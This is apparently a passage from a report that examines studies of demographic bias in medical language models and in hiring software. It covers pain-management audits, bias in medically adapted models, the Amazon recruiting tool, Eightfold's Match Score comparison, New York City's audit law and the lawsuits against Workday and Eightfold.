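The words "overprescription" and "underprescription" imply a correct level of prescribing, but the opioid test does not define one. It compares each patient with an unlabelled one, without establishing whether either should receive an opioid. The woman with fevers and abdominal pain may have an infection that needs antibiotics, in which case a higher probability of morphine does not help her. Cutting the cases short also removes details that a doctor would use to decide whether to prescribe an opioid.

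The models could not make such decisions anyway. Maslenkova and colleagues print sample continuations for a man with worsening chest pain and nausea. The HC4 Llama model prescribed him an antibiotic, and the SlimPajama version produced a confused passage about a heart-lung transplant. The scores measure associations between words in very small models, so they are useful for studying a corpus but are weak evidence of what a working medical assistant would prescribe.

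Roy and colleagues tested four models on the ten cases about pain after surgery in Q-Pain, a set of pain cases for which a clinician had recorded the right answer. In each case, the correct answer is to prescribe an opioid at the low dose, one week's supply. The researchers presented the cases with eight combinations of patient race and gender. All four models prescribed the opioid almost every time, but they chose the correct dose less reliably. When the researchers added a two-week option and "None of the above" to the original choice between one week and four, the share of correct doses fell by 21 percentage points on average. The fall was largest for GPT-4.1 mini. Its errors did not differ significantly by race or gender, so a test that only compared groups would have missed them.

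### Whether the differences survive in larger models

Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of the sensitivity to demographic labels to diminish in larger models, and recent audits give this some support. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models, ranging from 3 billion to several hundred billion parameters, on 50 Q-Pain cases and six of their own. They varied the patient's race and sex, either by stating them or by changing the name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The choice of model made far more difference. The share of responses that gave the White male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across models.

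Young and Matthews's results are more conclusive for ratings of pain than for prescriptions. In the first part of the study, which used four models and the six new cases, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. They tested only race and sex, so the audit has no bearing on the age pattern in the HC4 models.

A finding of no racial difference does not rule out differences by other traits. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Pain Management*, gave ten models 1,000 cases of acute pain, each in 34 sociodemographic versions. *Socio-Demographic Gaps in Pain Management Guided by Large Language Models*, Leyfman's summary of the published results, reports that the models rated patients with low incomes or no job as high-risk, yet recommended fewer opioids for them than for other patients with identical clinical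 details. The HC4 experiment did not vary income or employment.

These models differ from the HC4 models in more than size. They were trained on broad data, and most went through post-training, which can make a model answer carefully when a prompt mentions race. The audits also recorded the models' answers, while the HC4 test measured the probability of the next word. Testing the effect of a medical corpus at a larger scale would require training a large model on HC4 alone and comparing it with one trained on the web.

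Roy and colleagues did find one model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose doses differed significantly by race and gender after they added details such as the patient's mental health history. When they then put passages from a collection of 77 guidelines on pain and surgical care into the prompt, the difference was no longer detectable. On the original cases, the guidelines raised the model's share of correct doses from 15% to 88%. Some of the improvement in consistency may have come from the model giving a usable answer more often. For GPT-4o mini, the guidelines made doses for otherwise identical patients less consistent. Still, the result suggests a few relevant guidelines in the prompt can greatly change a model's prescribing, even though guidelines make up a negligible part of a corpus like HC4.

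## Med42, OpenBioLLM and HuatuoGPT: general models adapted to medicine

Teaching medicine to a general-purpose model that already writes well costs less than training a medical model from scratch, as the HC4 team did. Med42, OpenBioLLM and HuatuoGPT were adapted this way, and each has about 70 billion parameters. Med42 and OpenBioLLM are based on Meta's Llama 3, and HuatuoGPT is based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Finding out whether medical training made such a model fairer requires comparing it with the general model it came from, but few studies make this comparison.

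### How a general model becomes a medical one

Developers usually adapt a general model to medicine by continuing its pretraining on medical text, fine-tuning it on medical questions and answers, or both. *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) describes several examples. Meditron is a version of Llama 2 with continued pretraining on medical articles, abstracts and guidelines. PMC-LLaMA was trained on 4.8 million papers and 30,000 textbooks, then fine-tuned to follow medical instructions. MedAlpaca relied on fine-tuning with flashcards and question-answer pairs.

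Both steps change the model's weights only as far as this helps it predict the new text. A paper on kidney disease gives the model little reason to revise what it has learned about nurses and builders, and a paper that repeats an old association will strengthen it. Some cheap methods leave the original weights untouched. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

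W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. At a typical rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. They can still change the model's answers a great deal, but everything the model learned in pretraining remains in W.

### Bias in general models, and when a difference is justified

General models already treat otherwise identical patients differently. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (2025), Omar, Soffer and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 demographic versions. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, puts the total at more than 1.7 million outputs, or about six from each model for each version of a case. The models' recommendations varied with race, housing, income and sexual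 or gender identity in ways the medical facts did not support. For some patients labelled LGBTQIA+, the models recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as having a high income.

Treating patients differently because of a trait can be good medicine if the trait changes how likely a disease is, how risky a treatment is, or what care is possible after discharge. For example, a doctor may reasonably admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover from an operation. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, argue that race, language, insurance, income and housing should not affect a patient's urgency unless they change the clinical severity or the available history. By that rule,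 a patient's language is a reason for caution only when the nurse cannot take a full history without an interpreter.

The size of a difference also matters. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 invented patients with rheumatoid arthritis and made 97% of them women, exaggerating a real difference, since the true share is about 66%. Similarly, higher rates of depression in a group might justify somewhat more screening, but not a mental health assessment for every member who comes in with a broken wrist. The best check is to find out from doctors or guidelines what each version of the case requires, then compare the model's answers with that standard as well as with each other.

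### The Nantes study of French patient records

In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026), Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues from Nantes University and its hospital tested whether models would guess a patient's gender from social details alone. They started with 1,700 anonymised notes on patients' social history and kept the 958 that gave an occupation and at least three social details, such as marital status, housing or tobacco use. Men made up 52% of these patients.

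French grammar reveals gender in many words, so the researchers turned each note into a list of neutral entries. A nurse, for instance, became "infirmier/infirmière", with both the male and the female form. Nine models then guessed the patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), where 4 meant "uncertain". Six were general-purpose models and three were Med42, OpenBioLLM and HuatuoGPT. The bias score measures how far the guesses are from 4:

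bias score = ± √(average of (guess − 4)²)

Scores range from −3 to +3, and are positive if the guesses lean male overall and negative if they lean female. A model that always answers "uncertain" scores 0. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.25 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.65, so both made confident guesses that leaned male. The medical models leaned the same way as the general models they were compared with, but their bias scores were slightly higher.

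This score does not distinguish a general preference for men from confident guessing in both directions. A model that answers 6 for all of 100 patients scores +2, and so does one that answers 6 for 51 patients and 2 for the other 49. The first model never guesses that a patient is a woman, while the second may be following occupational stereotypes or even guessing correctly.

The researchers therefore also used odds ratios to measure how closely the guesses followed particular details. An odds ratio of 3 between manual work and a male guess means the odds of a male guess are three times as high for manual workers as for everyone else. Most models showed a strong association between manual work and male guesses, with ratios from 1.36 to 17.64. For the French category of "employees", which covers clerical, sales and service jobs, the ratios for female guesses ranged from 1.58 to 7.97.

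On a subset of 100 records, Med42 associated occupations with gender more strongly than Llama 3.3 did, and OpenBioLLM did so less strongly. OpenBioLLM could still have the higher bias score, because a model that predicts "male" for everyone gets a high score even though its predictions don't depend on occupation. Ngo and colleagues see the difference between the two medical models as a sign that the choice of adaptation data matters.

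The comparison has a serious weakness. Med42 and OpenBioLLM were built on Llama 3 70B, but the researchers instead tested Llama 3.3 70B, a later release that Meta had trained further. If Meta's changes made Llama 3.3 guess less often, Med42 and OpenBioLLM would look more biased even if their medical training had no effect. HuatuoGPT is a better test because the researchers also tested Qwen2.5 72B, the model it was built on. HuatuoGPT was slightly more biased than Qwen2.5 too, but one pair of models is little evidence about medical adaptation in general.

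The task is also artificial, since a hospital would not ask a model to guess a patient's gender. The researchers give one example of how such a guess could cause harm, in which a model suggested a menstrual problem for a patient recorded as male, but they did not measure how often this happens. When they told a Qwen model to ignore grammatical clues to gender, it answered "uncertain" every time, so a clear instruction may suppress the guess even if the association remains. When nine young adults at a French university did the same task, five relied on stereotypes and four gave mostly neutral answers.

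### Other comparisons with the original model

Poulain and colleagues tested Meditron 70B alongside Llama 2 70B, the model it was adapted from, and six other models. Their main test used Q-Pain, the set of pain cases that later audits also used, varying the patients' race and gender across eight combinations. In three of the five types of case, Meditron was less likely to give pain medication to Hispanic women than to some other groups. Palmyra-Med, another medical model, favoured Hispanic women for chronic cancer pain, and GPT-4 favoured them for pain after surgery. The researchers do not single out any such gap in Llama 2.

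Medical training may therefore have introduced a bias in Meditron, but the evidence is weak. Each type of case had only ten examples, and the test that compared all the groups at once found no significant difference. The reported gaps come from comparing the groups two at a time. Eight groups make 28 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold one or two pairs per type of case would differ by chance. On two further tasks, one on the perception of patients and the other on referrals or scans, no model showed a significant difference by race or gender.

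Aljohani and colleagues found a clear improvement after fine-tuning. They adapted Qwen2.5 7B to triage in children's emergency care, where staff rank patients from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The training data combined 245 cases written by experts with 117,247 written by a language model. The model-written cases carried urgency levels assigned by nurses. The researchers then tested both versions of Qwen on 352 real cases, adding one phrase at a time about the patient's race, insurance, housing or other circumstances.

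| | Original Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed when a phrase was added | 16.02% | 5.27% |
| Average change in urgency level | 0.1706 | 0.0534 |

The fine-tuned model changed its answer about a third as often, but some of this drop may reflect greater consistency in general rather than less bias. The original model had no training in following instructions, so any extra sentence might have disturbed it, while fine-tuning taught the new version to give one of five answers. Adding an irrelevant phrase, such as the colour of the patient's shirt, would show how much of the 16.02% was related to social traits. Some of the changes may also be justified, because the added phrases included concerns about safety at home, which are a good reason to see a bruised child quickly.

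A model can give consistent answers in a counterfactual test and still have learned from biased labels. Studies that Aljohani and colleagues cite found that nurses' triage decisions differ by patients' race, language and insurance. A model could learn this pattern from subtler clues in the case notes, which the test would not detect because it measures only the effect of the added phrase.

The two results are compatible. Qwen2.5 was trained on the decision the researchers tested, with a target answer for each case. Meditron's medical articles contained no such targets for prescribing painkillers. A task-specific dataset may therefore do more than a domain-specific one to make a model consistent, at least on that task, but establishing this would take several matched pairs.

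Broader rankings of medical models are less useful here. *CLINIC* (2025), a multilingual test of health models, found that the medical group stereotyped more than the other groups and had the strongest tendency to link medical roles and conditions with particular nationalities. But such groups can differ in size, age and original model as well as in medical training. Aljohani and colleagues tested MedGemma and MedLLaMA2 without the general models they were built from, so their results cannot show what the medical training changed.

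### How the test affects the answer

FairMedQA, a set of exam questions for measuring bias in medical models, does not settle the question either. The first version, published as *AMQA* by Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), tested five models, all of them general-purpose. Its results are more useful as a warning about how much the measured size of a bias depends on the test.

The researchers took 801 cases from US medical licensing questions, removed the demographic details and wrote six versions of each: Black and white, female and male, low and high income. One language model wrote a background for the patient and another worked it into the case. A third model, GPT-4o mini, then answered the question. If the new background did not change the answer, it was rewritten up to two times. The researchers compared their results with those in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language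 Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2024), which changed only the patient's gender or ethnicity in a different set of cases. The table shows the gap in accuracy between each pair of groups, in percentage points.

| | Gender, label only | Gender, with background | Race, label only | Race, with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.5 | 16.9 | 1.1 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 14.1 | 4.2 | 18.7 |

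Xiao and colleagues see the larger gaps as a sign of a more sensitive test. But the added backgrounds sometimes change more than the trait being tested. In one example, the model has to work out how a chemotherapy drug acts after a patient loses some hearing. The white patient is affluent and was treated at a leading cancer centre, while the Black patient is poor and could not have certain standard treatments because of his insurance. Those limits are a clue about which drug he received, so a different answer could be reasonable. The selection process also favours backgrounds that mislead a model, which makes the gaps larger than they would be for ordinary patients.

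Tests that change only a label can find very little bias. *Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral* reports no significant gap in accuracy when the general-purpose Mistral 7B answered 4,659 exam questions with varied gender, ethnicity and age. In *Calibrated?*, however, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested nine general and biomedical models on 2,364 medical questions and found that describing a patient as homosexual consistently lowered performance. Identity labels also made the models' confidence a less reliable guide to whether they were right. If a hospital sends only the low-confidence answers to a doctor, errors about some patients would be more likely to go unreviewed.

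Multiple-choice questions also miss bias in how an answer is worded. Experts read each response to EquityMedQA, a collection of open-ended health questions. According to Xiao and colleagues, the experts judged 12.6% of responses biased. Expert review can catch a false claim about race in an otherwise correct answer, but it is slow and its results depend on who the experts are.

### What medical adaptation leaves in place

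Ahsan and colleagues looked for where a model stores a patient's gender and race. They applied activation patching, the method Yahia and colleagues used to study stereotypes, to OLMo 7B Instruct, a general-purpose model. When they asked it to describe example patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. They then gave the model the sentence "The patient is Male", saved its activation at the word "Male" in one middle layer, and inserted that activation at the name of the disease in the original request. When they at least doubled the strength of the activation, every patient the model described was a man, and the rest of the description stayed much the same.

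An activation taken from the words "prostate cancer" had the same effect, although the text didn't mention a man. It also worked outside medicine. The researchers inserted it into 26 sentences about people in jobs such as nursing and teaching, which the model had previously continued with female pronouns. In 25 of them, the model wrote about a man instead.

OLMo therefore seems to use much the same internal signal for gender in a medical case as in a sentence about a secretary. If other models work similarly, continued pretraining on medical papers would build on this signal and the associations attached to it. Developers could not simply delete the signal, because a medical model has to link prostate cancer to men. The signal for race was more spread out across the model, and the researchers could alter it only partly, which would make targeted correction harder.

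The same method shows that the signal can affect a clinical judgment. The researchers removed gendered words from 1,000 hospital notes about patients with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The model answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the female signal inserted than with the male one. The difference between Black and white patients was 8.25 points. Both figures varied considerably with the wording of the question. Women are diagnosed with depression more often than men, so part of the gender gap could be justified, but the experiment had no correct answers to check this against.

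This study did not adapt OLMo to medicine, so applying its findings to Med42 or HuatuoGPT is an inference. That inference fits the evidence that ordinary post-training leaves the mechanism behind stereotypes largely intact. Repeating the experiment on a medical model and the general model it was adapted from would show whether medical training changes the signal itself or only how the model uses it.

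### Insurance and other local categories

Associations can also differ between countries because the training text differs. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested the general-purpose Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. They varied the patient's sex, education, income, health insurance and ethnicity (Han Chinese or a minority) across 19 clinical cases, which produced 45,600 responses.

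The largest difference in treatment advice concerned insurance. The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones, and the difference was significant in 16 of the 19 cases. The gaps for ethnicity (1.1 points) and income (0.8 points) were smaller. Qwen accounted for most of the insurance gap.

Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as possible refusals of treatment, because Chinese hospitals have a financial reason to avoid patients who may not be able to pay. This is plausible, since a referral can help a patient who needs a specialist, but lack of insurance does not make chest pain more likely to need one. The models may instead have been directing patients towards cheaper care. Doctors could distinguish these explanations by checking whether the recommended hospital offered something the patient needed.

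The researchers contrast this with an earlier study in which GPT-4's referrals did not differ significantly by race. That study did not vary insurance, so GPT-4 might have shown the same gap if it had. Either way, an audit of these models that checked only sex and ethnicity would have missed their largest difference in referrals. HuatuoGPT comes from the Qwen family, so insurance would be an obvious trait to test, but the Nantes study measured only gender.

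## Hiring software: a specialised model, general models and the Workday lawsuit

A hospital can compare a model's advice with a guideline or a second doctor's opinion. Employers rarely have an equivalent standard, so developers of hiring software mostly train and test it on earlier recruiters' decisions, including any biased ones.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In the best-known example, an Amazon team began building programs in 2014 to pick out the best job applicants. Dastin (2018) described the project in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on accounts from five people who knew about it. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool gave each applicant one to five stars.

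The training résumés covered ten years, and most came from men. By 2015, Amazon had noticed that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

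Amazon edited the models to treat the known terms neutrally, but the models could still have found other ways to sort candidates unfairly. The company disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

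These models were much simpler than a large language model, but large language models have the same problem with text. The word "women's" is an almost explicit reference to the applicant's gender, and an engineer can remove it. A verb like "executed" is a proxy that is weak evidence of gender by itself, but a model that combines thousands of such words can often distinguish men's résumés from women's.

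Dastin does not say whether the models learned from who was hired or only from who applied. If they learned from hiring decisions, and managers had turned down qualified women, the data had label bias. If they learned what a typical applicant's résumé contained, the main problem was the shortage of women among applicants. The remedies differ, because adding more women's résumés does not correct a record of unfair rejections.

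### Which defects in the data do most harm

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared these defects in *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?* by deliberately introducing them into training data. They used five datasets of tabular records, on subjects such as income and credit risk, and two of medical images. To create underrepresentation, they removed some of the disadvantaged group's records. To create label bias, they changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, much as a prejudiced manager might record qualified women as unsuitable. They then tested the models on data without these defects.

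The table shows the true positive rate gap for some of the datasets, where 0.08 means 8 percentage points.

| Dataset and trait | Original data | 80% of the group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | 80% of positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), gender | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Credit risk (German), age | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
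| Chest X-rays (NIH), gender | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Employment (Folktables), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

On the income data, mislabelling a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive cases widened the gap as much as removing the whole group. Removing 80% of the group made almost no difference.

Proxies help explain why label bias did a lot of damage in some datasets and little in others. A model can apply a bias learned from false labels to one group only if it can tell the groups apart. Ceccon and colleagues measured this with AUC, which here is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. In the income data, the AUC for gender was 0.93 with all 13 features. When the researchers removed the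 features most closely related to gender, one at a time, the AUC fell to 0.56 and flipped labels had much less effect on the gap.

Labels can still be wrong when the proxies are weak. In the employment and COMPAS data, flipping labels lowered the true positive rate for both groups, so the gap between them stayed small. The model remained fairly even-handed by that measure, but it missed more qualified people in both groups.

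These experiments did not use résumés, and a real manager's prejudice would probably be systematic rather than random. Underrepresentation may also matter more for text, because a model trained on little text in a dialect may interpret it poorly. But the finding about proxies is a serious warning for hiring. A developer can drop eight of 13 columns from a table, but removing every word that correlates with gender from a résumé would make it of little use to a recruiter.

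### Match Score against nine general-purpose models

Eightfold, which sells hiring software, has made one of the strongest claims for specialised data. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared the company's Match Score model, trained on hiring records to rate how well a candidate fits a job, with nine general-purpose models.

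The study used about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. Software removed names, locations and contact details from each résumé and arranged the rest under headings such as skills and education. Every model received the same masked text. The general-purpose models also received a prompt with a list of what to assess and an instruction not to judge candidates on protected traits. A candidate counted as selected by a model if their score was at or above that model's median.

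The researchers again measured accuracy with AUC, which here is the chance that a model ranks a random successful candidate above a random unsuccessful one. Successful candidates had, for example, reached an on-site interview, received an offer or been hired. The fairness columns show the lowest impact ratio among the groups.

| Model | AUC | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
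| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
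| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Match Score was the most accurate model by AUC and had the highest ratio for race. DeepSeek R1 was the only general-purpose model to stay above the 0.8 warning line for race, and no general-purpose model did when the researchers combined race with gender. GPT-4o and o3-mini had better gender ratios than Match Score.

The selection rates behind three of the race ratios show which groups each model favoured.

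| Group | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native American or Alaska Native | 66.9% | 59.3% | 46.2% |
| Asian | 64.3% | 76.6% | 66.2% |
| Black | 66.3% | 65.9% | 53.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 66.9% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 66.9% | 64.4% | 52.1% |
| Two or more races | 67.2% | 69.0% | 54.4% |
| White | 66.4% | 68.5% | 56.9% |

GPT-4o's lowest rate was for Native American candidates and its highest was for Asian candidates:

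59.3 ÷ 76.6 = 0.774

For Match Score, the same calculation gives 64.3 ÷ 67.2 = 0.957. The margins of error are 0.071 for GPT-4o and 0.060 for Match Score, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two ratios, but it could explain why GPT-4o's fell just below 0.8.

### What the comparison leaves open

Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that a purpose-built model can be more accurate and fairer. All four work for Eightfold, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

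The comparison cannot show that specialised data made Match Score fairer, because Match Score differed from the general-purpose models in more than its data. It had also learned from past hiring outcomes and had safeguards against bias, while the general-purpose models had no examples or fine-tuning. Amazon's tool learned from specialised data too and was biased, so narrow data alone does not produce equal selection rates.

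The label is also a problem because it records what recruiters decided, which may differ from how well the person would have done the job. If the recruiters underrated a group, a model that agrees with them gets a better accuracy score. The paper doesn't say whether the recruiters saw the candidates' Match Scores when they made those decisions. If they did, part of the model's accuracy would come from its influence on them. The accuracy advantage also almost disappears on F1, which combines precision and the true positive rate at the median cut-off. Match Score's F1 was 0.753 and GPT-4.1's was 0.749.

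The race ratios depend heavily on the selection rates for Asian candidates. GPT-4o and Llama 4 selected Asian candidates at a higher rate than any other group, while Match Score selected them at the lowest rate. Without Asian candidates, the lowest ratio would be 59.3 ÷ 71.7 = 0.83 for GPT-4o and 46.2 ÷ 56.9 = 0.81 for Llama 4. GPT-4o selected Black candidates 96% as often as white candidates. The general-purpose models may be biased towards Asian candidates, or Asian candidates may have applied for jobs that matched their résumés better.

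Pooling different jobs can produce a low ratio even when a model treats everyone alike. Suppose it selects 80% of applicants for engineering jobs and 50% for sales jobs, whatever their group. If 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B apply for engineering, and the rest apply for sales, the overall rates are:

Group A: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%

Group B: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56%

The impact ratio is 56 ÷ 74 = 0.76, below the warning line. Pooling can also hide unequal treatment within each job. Anzenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot account for which groups apply for which jobs. They do not report past success rates or true positive rates by group, so readers cannot check whether the similar selection rates reflect similar qualifications.

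Candidates who stated their race but not their gender also affect the figures. GPT-4o selected 64.4% of Native American women and 61.2% of Native American men, but only 59.3% of Native American candidates overall, so it must have selected a smaller share of those whose gender was not recorded.

A cut-off at the median also selects a far larger share of candidates than most employers do. Match Score selected about two-thirds of candidates in this test, while an employer with 200 applicants and ten interview slots would select 5%. Groups can pass a low cut-off at equal rates and still be unequally represented among the ten highest-scoring candidates.

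Equal selection rates do not show that a model treated each applicant fairly. A model could select the same share of every group and still choose the wrong people from one group. It could also reject a woman because she attended a women's college and keep the rate equal by selecting another woman.

### Small changes to a résumé

A counterfactual test can detect some of this unfairness to individuals. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues used one in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) to test general-purpose models on ranking applicants and summarising their résumés. Their materials were 525 synthetic résumés, 1,175 from a public collection and 154 job advertisements. They added first names that suggest a Black woman, white woman, Black man or white man, all with the surname Williams.

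The four ranking models turned each résumé and job advertisement into an embedding and ranked the résumés by how close they were to the advertisement. The researchers then changed the name on each highly ranked résumé and checked whether it kept its place:

exclusion = top n résumés whose altered version falls outside the top n ÷ n

On the synthetic résumés, the models excluded an average of 45.75% of their top five. Replacing a name with another from the same group had a similar effect, so this figure may not show severe discrimination. Adding ten typing errors or changing the spacing also removed résumés. Replacing line breaks with spaces made Mistral's ranking model drop 72.76% of its top five.

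Much of the effect therefore comes from general instability. A tester who swapped only Black and white names would have attributed all of it to race. The instability is itself a problem, since a qualified applicant can lose an interview because of a line break.

Instability explains only part of these results. With Mistral's model, changing a male name to a female one pushed a résumé out of the top five 63.28% of the time, compared with 27.93% for the reverse change. The favoured group also varied between models. In one test of the top tenth of résumés, white men were the most selected group 72.73% of the time with Mistral's model, and white women 5.19%. With Cohere's model, white women were the most selected group 48.05% of the time, and Black men 3.90%. An employer that switched models could reduce one group's disadvantage and create one for another.

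Clubs, awards and volunteering can also suggest an applicant's background. When the researchers added such details, exclusion rose by a further 16.41 percentage points for changes from white to Black and by 2.90 points for changes from Black to white. Eightfold's software masks names, but these details would remain unless it removed them too.

The summaries differed less. The researchers compared features such as readability and positive tone, which personnel staff confirmed were reasonable guides to their preferences. Changing the applicant's gender made almost no difference. Changing race produced a significant difference in 16.76% of the statistical tests for Mixtral 8x7B, the highest rate of any model tested. The paper's discussion describes a worst-case figure of about 20% as the share of candidates described less favourably, but it is actually a share of tests.

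Two of the four researchers worked at Cohere. Its ranking model had the lowest exclusion, and its Command-R model was the only one whose summaries showed no differences by race. Command-R had also written the synthetic résumés. The results for the public résumés were similar, so the use of Command-R is less likely to explain the overall pattern, but ideally someone without a product in the comparison would repeat the study.

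### What an independent test would need

An independent test of Match Score would have to separate the effects of its data and its design. Testers could fine-tune a general-purpose model on the same hiring records and train a second version of Match Score without the safeguards. Much of Match Score's fairness would be due to its data if the fine-tuned model became as fair, and to its safeguards if the version without them became biased.

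The testers would also need better labels than past decisions. They could ask several trained assessors to rate masked applications without seeing any model's score, then check how far the assessors agreed. Job performance can't provide a label for every applicant, because employers have no performance records for the people they rejected.

The results should cover each type of job separately and give each group's true positive rate at the cut-offs employers use. Tests that change an applicant's name should include control edits, such as swapping in another name from the same group, to measure how unstable the scores are. Eightfold's data did not include age or disability, so a broader test would need applicants willing to disclose them. Someone other than the seller should choose the employers and publish the counts behind every ratio.

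### New York City's audit law

New York City already requires a much simpler independent test. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must have had the tool audited within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it is using the tool.

If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor uses a scoring rate:

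scoring rate of G = members of G who score above the overall median ÷ members of G who receive a score

The auditor then calculates impact ratios from these rates for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. Eightfold's comparison used almost the same method, with candidate-job pairs from the dataset for one of the company's bias audits.

The law therefore shares many of that study's weaknesses. For example, suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, even if the ten highest scorers all belong to one group and the employer interviews only those ten.

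The audit doesn't cover age or disability, which are central to the case against Workday. It also doesn't check whether the selected candidates were qualified, what data the model was trained on or whether the labels were sound. Auditors may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which can exclude Native American applicants, the group GPT-4o selected at the lowest rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

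An employer can also decide that its tool falls outside the law, for instance because managers give the score little weight. Compliance is therefore hard to check from outside, since a missing audit does not prove a violation. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement. The European Union's AI Act is broader and classes many hiring tools as high-risk.

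### The lawsuit against Eightfold

The lawsuit *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* concerns transparency rather than the fairness of Eightfold's scores. Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that the case raises the question of whether an AI-generated score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. This US law gives people rights over reports companies compile about them, such as credit histories. If the law applies to these scores, employers would need an applicant's permission to obtain one for a hiring decision, and applicants could see and dispute the information behind it.

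That question was still before the court in October 2026. A win for the applicants would let them correct a wrong job title or a missing qualification. It would not show whether Match Score treats groups equally, because a difference in selection rates is not visible in one person's file.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley sued Workday, another supplier of hiring software, in 2023, alleging discrimination on grounds of race, age and disability. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and had been rejected every time. The US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised these allegations in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

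Mobley relies on disparate impact, a legal theory that does not require proof of intent to discriminate. The applicants must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. Impact ratios can help them show a disparity, but not identify the practice or prove causation.

Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024, the court allowed the case to proceed because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegate part of their hiring to Workday's software. The court distinguished the software from a spreadsheet that only sorts applicants by a rule the employer has chosen.

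The complaint also alleges that algorithms connected to Workday's platform were trained only on data about a company's existing employees, which would lead them to favour similar people. This resembles the problem with Amazon's data, but it remains an allegation. Workday told the court that the feature in question only connects employers to AI tools from other companies.

In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age claim together. The group covers people who had applied since September 2020 and whose applications Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. At this stage, Mobley only had to make substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position, so the order was not a finding of discrimination.

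### Bias tests that the applicants cannot see

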